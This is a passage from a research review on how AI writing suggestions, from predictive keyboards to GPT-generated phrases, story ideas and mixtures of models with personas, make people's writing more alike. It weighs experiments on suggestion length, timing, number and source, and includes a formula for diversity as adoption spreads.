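The middle row shows that the phrases changed what people wrote. If people had only tapped suggestions more often for words they would have used anyway, the share of their words that were on offer would have stayed at 51%. Arnold, Parvez and Kalai (2017) also observe in *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases* that people offered phrases often insert words they had not planned to type.

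The students didn't write any faster with phrases than with single words (20.0 words a minute, against 20.9). Accepting a phrase was quick, but they paused longer beforehand. They said phrases helped them more with wording, but complained that many were generic or trite, and 11 of the 20 preferred single words.

The analysis left out 19 of the 80 reviews because predictions had supplied more than 95% of their words. These could well have been the most uniform reviews. The study also had no keyboard without predictions, so it can't show whether single-word predictions have any effect, but the caption experiment can. Arnold's (2020) dissertation, *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, combines the two studies and concludes that single-word predictions make writing more predictable and that phrase predictions do so even more.

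### Inline suggestions in India and the United States

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) measured similarity between writers directly, and with a much stronger model. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one about a favorite food, one about a favorite public figure, one about a favorite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions, and the rest wrote unaided.

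OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the suggestions. It received the topic but no information about the writer's country. Each suggestion was at most ten words long and appeared in gray after the cursor. The editor requested one whenever the writer stopped typing for a tenth of a second, and the model took about half a second to respond. Most people leave longer gaps than a tenth of a second between keystrokes, so suggestions came almost constantly, about 46 per text.

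People accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, yet the model supplied 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one. A tool can therefore have considerable influence even when its acceptance rate is low.

Texts on the same topic became more alike within both countries. Their average cosine similarity rose by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. Between Indians and Americans, it rose from 0.48 to 0.54, or 0.44 standard deviations. Texts were of similar length in all four groups, so length probably doesn't explain the increase. The p-values are probably too small, because they come from ordinary t-tests on overlapping pairs.

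Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones to see how far each had moved toward the other. Suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided style, and Americans' writing 0.12 closer to Indians'. So both groups probably moved toward a common style nearer to the American one. Indians also used the suggestions more, which may explain some of the difference.

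The researchers also trained a program to predict a writer's country from a text. Its accuracy was 90.6% for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always choosing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. The sample was small, but the emails mention few festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country, so the drop suggests that style had converged as well as subject matter. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, because suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian texts.

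Suggestions also raised the share of different words within each Indian writer's text to about the American level, even though the texts as a group became more alike.

Some of the Indian writers who had suggestions described their culture in more general terms than those who didn't. One unaided writer described how the family celebrates Diwali, the festival of lights, by worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. A writer with suggestions also mentioned lamps, but gave more space to new clothes, gifts, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". Another unaided writer explained that they make biryani, a rice dish, in the Malabar style with nutmeg and eat it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while a writer with suggestions praised its "rich flavors" and "aromatic" rice. But one writer with suggestions did give specific detail about Ugadi, a new year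 festival, explaining that the family offers a special dish to the deities before anyone eats it.

These are examples that the researchers chose, and they come from different people, so nobody knows what the assisted writers would have written alone.

People mostly kept their own subjects when they had suggestions, though their descriptions became more alike. Suggestions may have changed what they wrote about, but the evidence is weak. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi as their favorite food, and none of the 24 without suggestions did. If suggestions had no effect, all three people who chose sushi would still be in the larger group about one time in five. The first festival suggested was always Christmas, but Indian participants wrote about it at nearly the same rate with suggestions (5 of 36) as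 without (3 of 24). None of them wrote about the first celebrity the model suggested.

### Text people accept and text they only see

Suggestions could make writing more alike in two ways. Many people may accept the same phrases from the model, or reading a suggestion may change what they type themselves. Arnold's dissertation notes that a phrase can remind someone of a topic even if they don't use its words, and that it can serve as an example of how such a text usually sounds. More varied suggestions would largely solve the first problem, but the second might also require showing fewer suggestions.

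Agarwal and colleagues' results don't show whether the suggestions made the text that people typed themselves more similar. About half of the writing in the assisted texts came from the model, which could be enough to raise similarity by itself. Their text editor recorded which characters came from the model, so they could have compared only the parts that people typed, but they did not report doing so.

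The restaurant reviews are a better test, because both keyboards inserted the same text for the same taps. Seeing more of a phrase was therefore enough to change what people wrote. But most of the change seems to have come through words they accepted. The percentages in the table imply that, with either keyboard, roughly a third of the words people typed by hand were being predicted at the time. This comparison could hide some influence on their typing, because people typed fewer words with the phrase keyboard and probably typed them where the predictions fit worst.

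This agrees with the results from Padmakumar and He's essays and Hohenstein and colleagues' chats, where most of the measured change was in text that the model supplied. But as the captions show, checking who wrote each word can miss the words that suggestions lead writers to leave out. If the writer taps "tennis", the only accepted word is one that would have been in the caption anyway, and the missing "green" is in neither the accepted text nor the typed text.

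A direct test would show some people suggestions they could read but not insert. Neither Agarwal and colleagues' study nor the two keyboard experiments included such a condition. Arnold's dissertation also includes an experiment in which suggested positive or negative phrases changed the tone of people's reviews, but people could insert those phrases too.

### Showing predictions less often, later or only on request

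Showing predictions only when the model is confident, as Smart Compose does, helped only a little in the caption experiment. Hiding about half the predictions recovered 0.28 of the 1.14 unpredictable words that people lost when predictions were always visible. The confidence interval runs from a slight worsening to a recovery of about 60%, so the true benefit could be larger. But a confidence cutoff keeps the predictions that are most tempting to accept, and Arnold and colleagues point out that text that suddenly appears attracts more attention than text that is always there.

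The same compromise has an uncertain effect on typing speed. *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (Quinn and Zhai, 2016) compared suggestions that were always shown, never shown, or shown only when their probability was above a cutoff. According to Arnold and colleagues, people were faster with the cutoff than with constant suggestions, but the caption experiment found no such difference. Participants in Quinn and Zhai's study copied text, so it can't show whether suggestions affect what people choose to write.

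Waiting longer before showing a suggestion would make the editor less distracting but might not change the finished text much. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 69% of rejected suggestions disappeared within half a second, usually because the writer had kept typing. A longer delay would prevent many of these from appearing, but people had probably barely read them.

The remaining suggestions would appear when people pause, which may be when they are easiest to influence. Arnold cites research showing that writers pause longest between sentences, while they plan the next one. Arnold also found that phrases offered at the start of a sentence differed more in tone from reviewers' original text than phrases offered in the middle. A tool could therefore wait until the writer has begun a sentence before offering to finish it, which would leave the writer to decide how the sentence starts.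 This approach wasn't tested in these experiments.

A keyboard could do something similar with words by waiting for the first letter. Once someone has typed "g", it can offer "green" but no longer "tennis". It could still lead the writer to "grass", and waiting would save fewer taps. Arnold and colleagues propose preventing and correcting typing errors instead of suggesting words. They expect this to influence content less, although it can still make invented words and deliberate misspellings harder to enter.

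Shortening predictions from phrases to single words has the best support, but the evidence comes from 20 students and a simple model that based each prediction on the previous four words. Agarwal and colleagues limited GPT-4o's suggestions to ten words and did not test other lengths.

Showing suggestions only on request doesn't prevent homogenization. In Padmakumar and He's study, writers had to request suggestions, and InstructGPT still made their essays more alike. But the instructions required writers to make some requests, and no group received the same suggestions automatically, so it is unclear whether showing suggestions only on request reduces the effect.

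None of these experiments varied the length or timing of suggestions from a current model. Arnold and colleagues expected suggestions to influence content more as predictions improved. A better model will more often predict the word the writer already had in mind, which saves time without changing the text. But when it predicts a different word, that word is more likely to fit the sentence, so the writer has less reason to reject it.

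## How many suggestions are shown

Showing more suggestions makes people's texts more different from one another only if people spread their choices across the suggestions. Suppose everyone sees the same three endings to a sentence and accepts one, with 70% taking the first, 20% the second and 10% the third. The chance that two people insert the same ending is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 54%. If they chose evenly, it would be 33%. Adding options that few people want barely lowers the chance of a match. If two new endings attracted only people who would have taken the third, and those three endings split the 10% equally, the chance would fall from 54% to 53%.

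Many tools draw their suggestions at random, so people don't all see the same list. A longer list gives each person more draws from the same pool. If 60% of a model's ideas for sea stories involve a treasure map, a writer who gets one idea has a 60% chance of seeing a map, and a writer who gets five has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If writers choose from their five at random, 60% of them still end up with a map. If they choose a map whenever they can, 99% do, and if they avoid maps whenever they can, only 8% do. A longer list can therefore make stories more alike, less alike or neither, depending on which ideas people prefer.

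### One story idea or five

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned 95 people to write without AI, 100 to a group that could request one story idea from AI, and 98 to a group that could request up to five.

Each click sent GPT-4 the same request for a three-sentence summary of a story on the topic, so people couldn't steer the model. They also couldn't paste the summary into their story, although they could have retyped it. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether just reading AI text changes what people write.

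Another 600 people then each rated six stories for novelty and usefulness, before learning whether the writers had used AI. Novelty meant how new, original and rare a story seemed. Usefulness meant how well it suited its readers and whether it could become a published book.

| Compared with stories written without AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
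| Similarity to the rest of the group, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Readers also found the stories more enjoyable when writers had access to AI ideas. When writers could get up to five ideas, readers found the stories better written and less boring too, but no funnier. Writers rated their own stories about the same with or without AI.

Less creative people gained the most. Before writing, everyone listed ten words as different from each other as possible, a rough measure of creativity. Access to five ideas raised the novelty of low scorers' stories by 10.7% and their usefulness by 11.5%. This brought their stories level with those of high scorers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas.

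Doshi and Hauser also express the two increases in similarity as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of the unaided stories' scores. The gain in novelty among less creative writers is also 10.7%, but this is a coincidence.

Access to five ideas instead of one reduced the convergence by only 0.15 points, or about a sixth. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the p-value for the five-idea group (0.003) implies a standard error of about 0.24 points.

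This is probably because the extra ideas came from the same model and prompt, as in the treasure map example. Also, people who could request up to five ideas requested 2.55 on average, and only a quarter requested all five.

Writers also stayed close to the first AI idea they saw. Stories in the one-idea group were 4.29 points more similar to the AI idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen one. Stories in the five-idea group were 4.11 points more similar by the same measure, but the researchers compared them only with the first idea each writer received. Either people mostly kept the first idea, or the later ones were so similar to it that switching made little difference.

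Extra ideas may help diversity a little more than the averages show. In the five-idea group, 95% of people requested at least one idea, compared with 82% in the one-idea group. This difference would have made the five-idea group's stories more alike even if the ideas had the same effect on everyone who saw them.

### One, three or six phrases in an email

It is easier to see how people spread their choices across suggested phrases, because they can insert a phrase directly. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people each wrote four emails, with zero, one, three or six suggestions shown at a time. The emails included a birthday message to a manager and a confirmation of a job interview. The suggestions came from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained further on business emails. Each suggestion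 was up to four words long, and the list appeared a quarter of a second after the last keypress, with the most likely phrase first.

| Average | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lists from which people accepted and kept a phrase | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Words from suggestions per email | – | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Time to choose a phrase | – | 2.4 s | 4.0 s | 5.5 s |
| Time to write the email | 196 s | 188 s | 209 s | 247 s |

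The emails averaged 46 words regardless of the number of suggestions, so the model supplied about a third of the text with one suggestion and more than 40% with three or six. People edited fewer of the phrases they accepted when they had more to choose from (18% with six suggestions, 26% with one), which suggests longer lists helped them find a phrase that fit.

Writers spread their choices fairly evenly across the suggestions. With three suggestions, 43% of the phrases they picked were first on the list, 33% second and 24% third. If everyone had seen the same list, two people who each picked a phrase would have picked the same one 35% of the time, barely above the 33% that perfectly even choices would give. With six suggestions, the figure is 21%, compared with 17% for perfectly even choices.

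But longer lists also led people to accept suggestions more often. For any two writers looking at the same list:

chance that both insert the same phrase = (acceptance rate)² × chance that two accepting writers match

With one suggestion, the chance that two people pick the same phrase is 0.10² × 1, or 1.0%. With three, it is also 1.0%, because people picked a phrase more often, from about 17% of lists. With six, it is 0.7%. On these numbers, showing three suggestions instead of one wouldn't reduce identical phrases, but showing six would reduce them by about a third.

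These estimates are rough because people stop seeing the same list as soon as their emails differ. The percentages are also averages over thousands of lists, and choices were probably less evenly spread on any particular list. Different phrases can also mean the same thing. The program showed the most likely phrases without checking that they differed in meaning, whereas Google's smart replies allow only one reply per intent.

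Buschek and colleagues compared how often common four-word phrases appeared in emails written with and without suggestions, but did not measure how similar the emails were to each other. In birthday emails, phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with suggestions, while phrases with "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common without them. In interview emails, people with suggestions more often used parts of "let me know if you have any questions" and less often mentioned the phone call they had just had. This looks like convergence on stock phrases, but the researchers picked these examples to illustrate the effect. The data are public and include about 39 emails per task for each number of suggestions, so someone could test for convergence across all the emails.

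Non-native English speakers, about 60% of the participants, used more suggestions than native speakers. They accepted a phrase from 17% of lists, compared with 12%, and their emails contained 21 suggested words on average, compared with 14. Their acceptance rate also rose more as lists got longer. They were more likely to say suggestions had led them to use words they wouldn't otherwise have used, and they felt less like the email's author. Longer lists may therefore be most useful to people writing in a second language, but could also make their writing converge the most.

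### A list or a continuous stream

A tool can also keep writing instead of offering a list. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022) had 18 people write birthday greetings and short vacation stories on their phones in three ways. They typed unaided, chose from three phrases of eight to twelve words, or watched GPT-2 add a word per second until they stopped it. With the list, they could also ask for three new phrases, and did so about five times per text.

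| Average per text | Typing alone | List of three | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 260 | 340 | 338 |
| Writing time, excluding time spent waiting for the model | 146 s | 189 s | 212 s |
| Keystrokes | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Backspaces | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Feeling of being the author (median, out of 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

With continuous text, people spent much of their effort deleting what they hadn't wanted to say. When they used the list, they typed about half as much as when writing alone, but most still felt they were the author. People may therefore not notice how much of a text comes from the list if they do the choosing.

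Ten of the 18 participants said the list inspired them to write things they wouldn't normally have thought of, and nine said the same of the continuous text. Half thought three suggestions were too few, and the rest thought the number was right. But for the birthday greeting, 14 preferred to type without AI, mostly because that made it easier to include something personal. Personal details would also keep greetings from resembling each other.

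Lehmann and colleagues did not compare different writers' texts, so their experiment doesn't show which version made writing more alike. The two versions also differed in how text enters the document, as well as in the number of options. Continuous text enters unless the writer stops it, whereas a phrase from the list enters only if the writer picks it.

### Whether people choose unusual options

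A varied list may not lead to varied choices, because people may prefer whatever is in the middle. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which poster they liked most. Some sets ranged from very plain to very busy, while others varied only slightly around a middle style. In the varied sets, people chose one of the two middle posters 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

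Two people choosing from a varied set of eight posters would pick the same one at least 19% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all eight were equally popular. At 19%, the eight posters would give about as much variety as five equally popular ones.

In the sets of similar posters, people chose the same two middle designs only 34% of the time. Chen and Jiao conclude that more varied sets make people more likely to choose the middle. But the similar sets contained two further copies of a middle design that the researchers did not count, and these probably took some of the choices. The preference for the middle in the varied sets is therefore more convincing than the difference between the two kinds of set. The result may not carry over to text, because the researchers made the posters by hand and because people can take in eight posters at a glance but have to read eight sentences one by one.

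*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), a study of engineering design with AI, similarly reports that many participants ruled out unconventional designs once they saw pictures of them, then picked the best of the rest.

There is also weak evidence that people like unusual text. Khan and Wester showed 16 people responses from four versions of a system. One version used ordinary sampling, and the other three used a higher temperature or steered away from the model's usual response. Only one person chose the ordinary version. If people had chosen at random, we would expect four to choose it, and there would be about a 6% chance that one or none would.

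### The time and attention that longer lists take

Buschek and colleagues estimate that each suggestion after the first added about 0.6 seconds to the time it took to choose one. People accepted about eight suggestions per email, so choosing from six instead of one would add roughly 25 seconds. But the emails took 59 seconds longer. People probably spent much of the extra time beyond that 25 seconds reading lists without choosing anything.

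In *How We Type with Word Suggestions*, Li and Feit (2025) tracked people's eyes as they typed on their own phones and found that 68% of glances at the suggestion list ended without them picking a word. In *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, Li and Feit (2026) report that picking a word can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke, so it saves time only if enough of the word is left to type.

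In the email experiment, 62% of people said three suggestions was the right number, while 44% said this of six and 34% of one. People might put up with reading more suggestions when speed matters less, such as when planning a story.

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of published guidelines, includes advice to offer diverse options, but not too many, and to put the most likely one first. It also suggests selecting the first option in advance so that people don't have to read the rest. This saves time but could concentrate people's choices on one option. In the email experiment, the most likely phrase always came first, so we can't tell how much of its popularity was due to its position. Showing the options in a different order to each person might spread choices more evenly, but it wouldn't remove every shared preference. When Chen and Jiao shuffled the posters,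 people still favored the middle ones.

### Variety within a list and variety between writers

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the number of suggestions and also measure how similar different writers' texts are. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) does both, repeating Doshi and Hauser's comparison of no ideas, one idea and up to five with a much more varied set of plots. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) found that diversity stayed near or above its level without AI when AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, but they did not vary the number of ideas.

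*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* varied the number of assistants rather than the number of suggestions. Its 247 participants wrote essays with no assistant, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both in different roles, such as one raising counterarguments and the other checking the logic. The average similarity of key points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The difference between one and two assistants was not quite significant (p = 0.065), and the assistants' different roles, rather than their number, could explain it. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants, and one participant said comments popping up from both were distracting.

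The number of suggestions matters less than how they differ between writers, as an older experiment without AI-written suggestions shows most clearly. In *Directed Diversity* (2021), 250 people each wrote five messages encouraging users of a fitness app to exercise. Some saw no prompt, and others saw one or three short phrases to inspire each message. The researchers either picked the phrases at random from a large collection or used a program to keep the prompts for different messages far apart in meaning.

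Random phrases made the messages less varied in meaning than no phrases did, and three random phrases reduced the variety more than one did. Sets of three random phrases tend to be more alike than single phrases are, because each set is a small sample of the same collection. Three phrases chosen by the program made the messages more varied than no phrases did. The program gave each writer three phrases that were similar to each other but different from the phrases for other messages, so the group as a whole saw a wide range.

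These differences are less certain than the reported statistics imply, because the researchers treated 50 random resamplings of the same messages as separate observations. Independent raters, who judged only messages written with one phrase or none, agreed that the program's phrases led to the most varied messages. But they found messages written with random phrases no more repetitive than those written without any, so the harm from random phrases is less certain than the benefit from the program's well-spread phrases.

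People also took longer to write a message when they were given phrases. They spent 44 seconds without a prompt, about 22 seconds more with one phrase, and another 12 seconds with three. They found the program's phrases harder to understand than random ones and used less of their wording. One person who got "review findings should be" struggled to connect it to a motivational message and tried to read it as looking back to see progress.

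## One source of suggestions for all writers, or many

Suggestions can vary within the list that one person sees or between the lists that different people see. Suppose three people are writing stories about the sea, and a tool shows each of them two ideas. If all three get one idea about a treasure map and one about a sea monster, each list is varied, but two writers who pick at random will choose the same theme half the time. If one writer gets two ideas about treasure maps, another gets two about sea monsters and the third gets two about mutinies, each list is repetitive, but no two writers will share a theme.

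An ordinary assistant's suggestions differ between writers mostly because of random sampling and what each person types. Developers can make the suggestions differ more by having the model play different characters, using several models, or giving the model information about the writer.

### Story plots from ten AI personas

In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman tested whether Doshi and Hauser's stories had converged because every AI idea came from the same prompt. They had ChatGPT invent ten personas, or profiles of imaginary authors with different cultural backgrounds, thinking styles and interests. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots in the manner of each persona, all about adventures on other planets. For comparison, the researchers ran Doshi and Hauser's prompt 30 times.

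| Plots compared | Average similarity (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| From one repeated prompt | 90.99 |
| From the same persona | 87.41 |
| From different personas | 82.93 |

If two people each got a random plot from the 300, the average similarity would be about 83.4, because most pairs would come from different personas.

The most distinctive plots came from the profile of Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, including one in which people have to communicate with aliens through balloon animals. The least distinctive plots came from the profile of Elena, a North American interested in business, perhaps because the model's usual plots already resemble hers.

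Personas don't explain the whole difference from the repeated prompt. GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots in one long list, so it could avoid repeating itself, while GPT-4 wrote the comparison plots in separate requests. The gap between 87.4 and 82.9 is better evidence of the personas' effect, since the same model wrote all 300 plots in the same way.

Wan and Kalman then recruited 100 people to write eight-sentence stories and analyzed 97 of them. 32 writers had no AI, 33 could request one plot, and 32 could request up to five, with plots drawn at random from the 300. Similarity fell by 0.49 points with one plot and 0.36 with up to five, but neither decrease was statistically significant. Doshi and Hauser had found increases of 0.87 and 0.72.

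Their results imply 95% confidence intervals of about −1.4 to +0.4 for one plot and −1.3 to +0.6 for five. Both exclude increases as large as Doshi and Hauser's, so the varied plots probably prevented much of the convergence. But similarity scores within a group are not independent, so the true intervals are wider. Also, no group received plots from the repeated prompt, so the comparison is between two experiments with different writers and models.

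It is less clear whether the varied plots made stories more diverse than unaided ones, because the study's tests gave conflicting results. In a mixed-effects model of all the pairs, stories by people with access to one plot were 1.07 points less alike than unaided stories (p = 0.019). With a single average score for each story instead, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.103), nor did they in a permutation test (p = 0.113). Those two tests are for any difference among the three groups, so they are less sensitive to a difference in just one. But a direct comparison of the one-plot and unaided stories, using the average scores, was also not significant (p = 0.064).

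Wan and Kalman calculate that their study had 55.4% statistical power, so a study of this size would detect a true effect as large as the one they observed only slightly more than half the time. They estimate that a proper test would need about 165 people. They also leave open whether varied plots improve individual stories as much as Doshi and Hauser's plots did.

### One model or a mixture of five

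Nguyen and colleagues compared a single model with a mixture of models in a much larger experiment on human-AI co-creation. People either proposed a scientific hypothesis, such as why stars might be disappearing one by one, or wrote a story of three to five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Each kind of task had four versions, and the researchers collected about 50 texts for each version in each of 11 settings, or 4,400 in all.

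The single model was Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The mixture combined Qwen3 with four models from other developers, and each of its requests included a persona, such as a crime novel enthusiast who lives in Washington.

People's hypotheses for the disappearing stars included an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three of Qwen's answers were a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

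The table shows how much the mixture raised diversity compared with Qwen alone when everyone used the AI. The figures are percentages of the diversity of texts people wrote unaided.

| How people and AI shared the work | Hypotheses | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| AI does everything and the person copies it | +43.8 | +46.2 |
| Person drafts, AI finishes | +13.8 | +18.4 |
| Person gives ideas, AI writes | +13.2 | +18.4 |
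| AI drafts, person edits | +4.4 | +13.5 |
| AI gives ideas, person writes | −2.0 | +7.6 |

The mixture helped most when people copied the AI's text and least when they wrote from its ideas, where little diversity had been lost. Even with Qwen alone, hypotheses people wrote from AI ideas were slightly more diverse than unaided ones, and stories were only slightly less diverse.

How much the AI supplied may explain why this result seems to contradict Wan and Kalman's, where varied plots appeared to matter even though people did all the writing. Wan and Kalman's writers got a whole plot, while the writers here got ideas of only three to five words and had to invent most of the story.

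For copied hypotheses, giving Qwen personas raised diversity by 23.8 points, and adding the other four models raised it by another 20 points. When people drafted a hypothesis and the AI finished it, personas added only 1.8 points and the other models added 12. Each model probably wrote only about ten texts per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a separate study to check that these diversity scores matched what readers notice, with GPT-5.4 as the single model and a mixture of ten other models with personas. Three people sorted batches of 20 hypotheses into groups that expressed much the same idea. On average, batches from unaided people contained 7.5 different ideas, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4, 7.2 for the mixture, and 8.5 for people who wrote from the mixture's ideas. The study covered only two tasks, but the diversity score ranked the batches in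 nearly the same order as the sorters did (a correlation of 0.92). A count of unique two-word phrases agreed with the sorters much less (0.39).

In another study, personas did not make models' writing as diverse as people's. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. They then built personas from those people's ages, native languages, education and other details, and had three models write metaphors as each person. Every model's metaphors were more alike than those of any human group, including people who had received AI ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 75.3% of the diversity of unaided people. Raising the temperature narrowed the gap but never closed it. GPT-4o mini came closest, at a temperature of 2, but at that setting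 about one word in seven was gibberish.

Dong and Yakura argue that spreading people across AI providers would not restore the lost variety, partly because models from different companies can give similar answers. But they compare each model separately, so their results don't show how varied the pooled answers from all three would be. The ten-model mixture in the sorting study came much closer to human diversity. That study also used invented characters with strong interests as personas, which may change a model's answers more than a person's age and education do.

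### How diversity changes as more people use a tool

So far these comparisons assume that either everyone uses the AI or nobody does. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for everything in between. They define diversity as the average difference between two texts picked at random from the whole group. Let x be the share of people who use the tool. There are three possible kinds of pair:

- Both texts are unaided, with probability (1 − x)². Their average difference is H, the diversity of unaided texts.
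- Both texts are AI-assisted, with probability x². Their average difference is A, the diversity of assisted texts.
- One text is unaided and the other is assisted, with probability 2x(1 − x). Their average difference is C.

Multiplying each difference by its probability and adding the results gives the diversity of the whole group:

diversity = (1 − x)²H + 2x(1 − x)C + x²A

Because x is squared, the graph of diversity against adoption is usually a curve and not a straight line. Suppose unaided texts differ by 0.60 on average, assisted texts by 0.50, and an assisted text differs from an unaided one by 0.65. Then:

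diversity = 0.60(1 − x)² + 1.30x(1 − x) + 0.50x² = 0.60 + 0.10x − 0.20x²

The slope is 0.10 − 0.40x, which is zero when x is 0.25.

| Share of people using the tool | Diversity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 |
| 25% | 0.613 |
| 50% | 0.600 |
| 75% | 0.563 |
| 100% | 0.500 |

Diversity rises at first because the assisted texts differ from the unaided ones, even though the assisted texts are fairly similar to each other. Once most people use the tool, few unaided texts remain, so diversity depends mainly on how similar the assisted texts are. A company that pilots a tool with a quarter of its staff could therefore find that it slightly increases diversity, although giving it to everyone would reduce diversity by a sixth.

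Early adoption raises diversity only if an assisted text differs from an unaided one more than two unaided texts differ from each other, because the slope at the start is 2(C − H). If C were 0.58 in this example, diversity would fall from the first user onward. In the experiment, several of the mixture's curves did peak at partial adoption.

An early rise in diversity isn't necessarily good either. In the example, it comes entirely from the contrast between assisted and unassisted writers, and the assisted writers' texts vary less than before. A reader who saw only those texts would find them repetitive at any level of adoption.

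The formula also assumes that the people who choose to use AI are like those who don't. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues let three new groups of 50 people decide whether to accept AI help with the hypothesis tasks. Half accepted when the AI offered a finished answer, 53% when it offered a draft to edit, and 67% when it offered ideas. Diversity was 84%, 94% and 105% of the unaided level, close to the 83%, 91% and 104% that the formula had predicted. Self-selection therefore made little difference to diversity here, but it may have affected quality, which was lower than predicted in all three groups.

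People have a reason to copy a single model's answers, even though doing so harms diversity most. In the main experiment, this improved quality the most and saved the most time.

### Predicting the effect before launch

A developer can't measure A or C before anyone has used the tool, but can generate texts with the model alone and compare them with unaided ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat assisted texts as a blend. A share λ of them resembles the model's own output, and the rest resembles what people write unaided. The prediction is:

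diversity = H + b × λx × (K − H) + c × (λx)² × (H + M − 2K)

Here M is the diversity of the model's own texts, and K is the average difference between a model's text and a person's. If the blend were exact, b would be 2, c would be 1, and the formula would be the earlier one with λx in place of x. The researchers instead estimated b and c from their data.

The researchers tested the prediction by leaving out one AI setting at a time, estimating b and c from the other nine, and predicting diversity for the missing one. They took λ from the setting with the same division of work but the other choice of models. The typical error was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.022 for a version without λ and 0.031 for one that used only the unaided diversity and the share of users.

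This is accurate enough to help when a developer changes the models behind an existing interface. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of writing, because the left-out setting always used the same tasks as the others.

The formula can also help in choosing a model. Suppose half of people use a tool and λ is 0.5, so λx is 0.25. With b at 2 and c at 1, a small increase in K then raises diversity six times as much as an equal increase in M. The difference between the model's texts and people's therefore matters more than the differences among the model's own texts. M matters more than K only when λx exceeds two-thirds, meaning nearly everyone uses the tool and it shapes most of what they write. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with their fitted formula for stories at 50% adoption. However, a model's texts can also differ from people's because they are strange or wrong, so a high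 K isn't a goal by itself.

### Two assistants for the same writer

Nguyen and colleagues' mixture varied what people saw from one person to the next. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, some writers instead had two assistants at once, and their key points were slightly more varied than those of writers with one.

In the group with one assistant, the researchers randomly assigned each writer to either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Although the group used models from two companies, its key points were still significantly more alike than those of people without AI (p = 0.033). This supports Dong and Yakura's doubts about spreading people across providers, at least when the assistants are used for the same job.

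Everyone in the group with two assistants had both models, each with a different role. For a creative essay, one assistant commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure and pacing. Researchers could give one assistant both roles to find out whether the small advantage over a single assistant came from the roles or from the mix of models.

Compared with writing without AI, one assistant raised essay quality by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and two raised it by 0.23. The difference between one and two was not significant, so adding a second assistant did not clearly lower quality.

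### Different instructions to the same model

People can also get different help from one model by asking for different things. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College three times, with a different prompt each time. In one prompt, they simply asked it to improve the essay. In another, they asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and make the paragraphs more coherent. In the last, they told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. With the originals and a set of essays written entirely by AI, they had 6,875 essays.

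GPT-5 then scored every essay from 1 to 5 on features such as the depth of its argument and how well its parts connected. The researchers measured homogenization as the fall in the variance of these scores:

homogenization index = 1 − (variance after rewriting ÷ variance of the originals)

An index of 0.5 means that half the variance has gone, and a negative index means that the scores have spread out.

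| Prompt | Argument depth | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the essay | +0.47 | +0.78 |
| Specific instructions | −0.89 | +0.68 |
| Rewrite in your own way | +0.52 | +0.69 |

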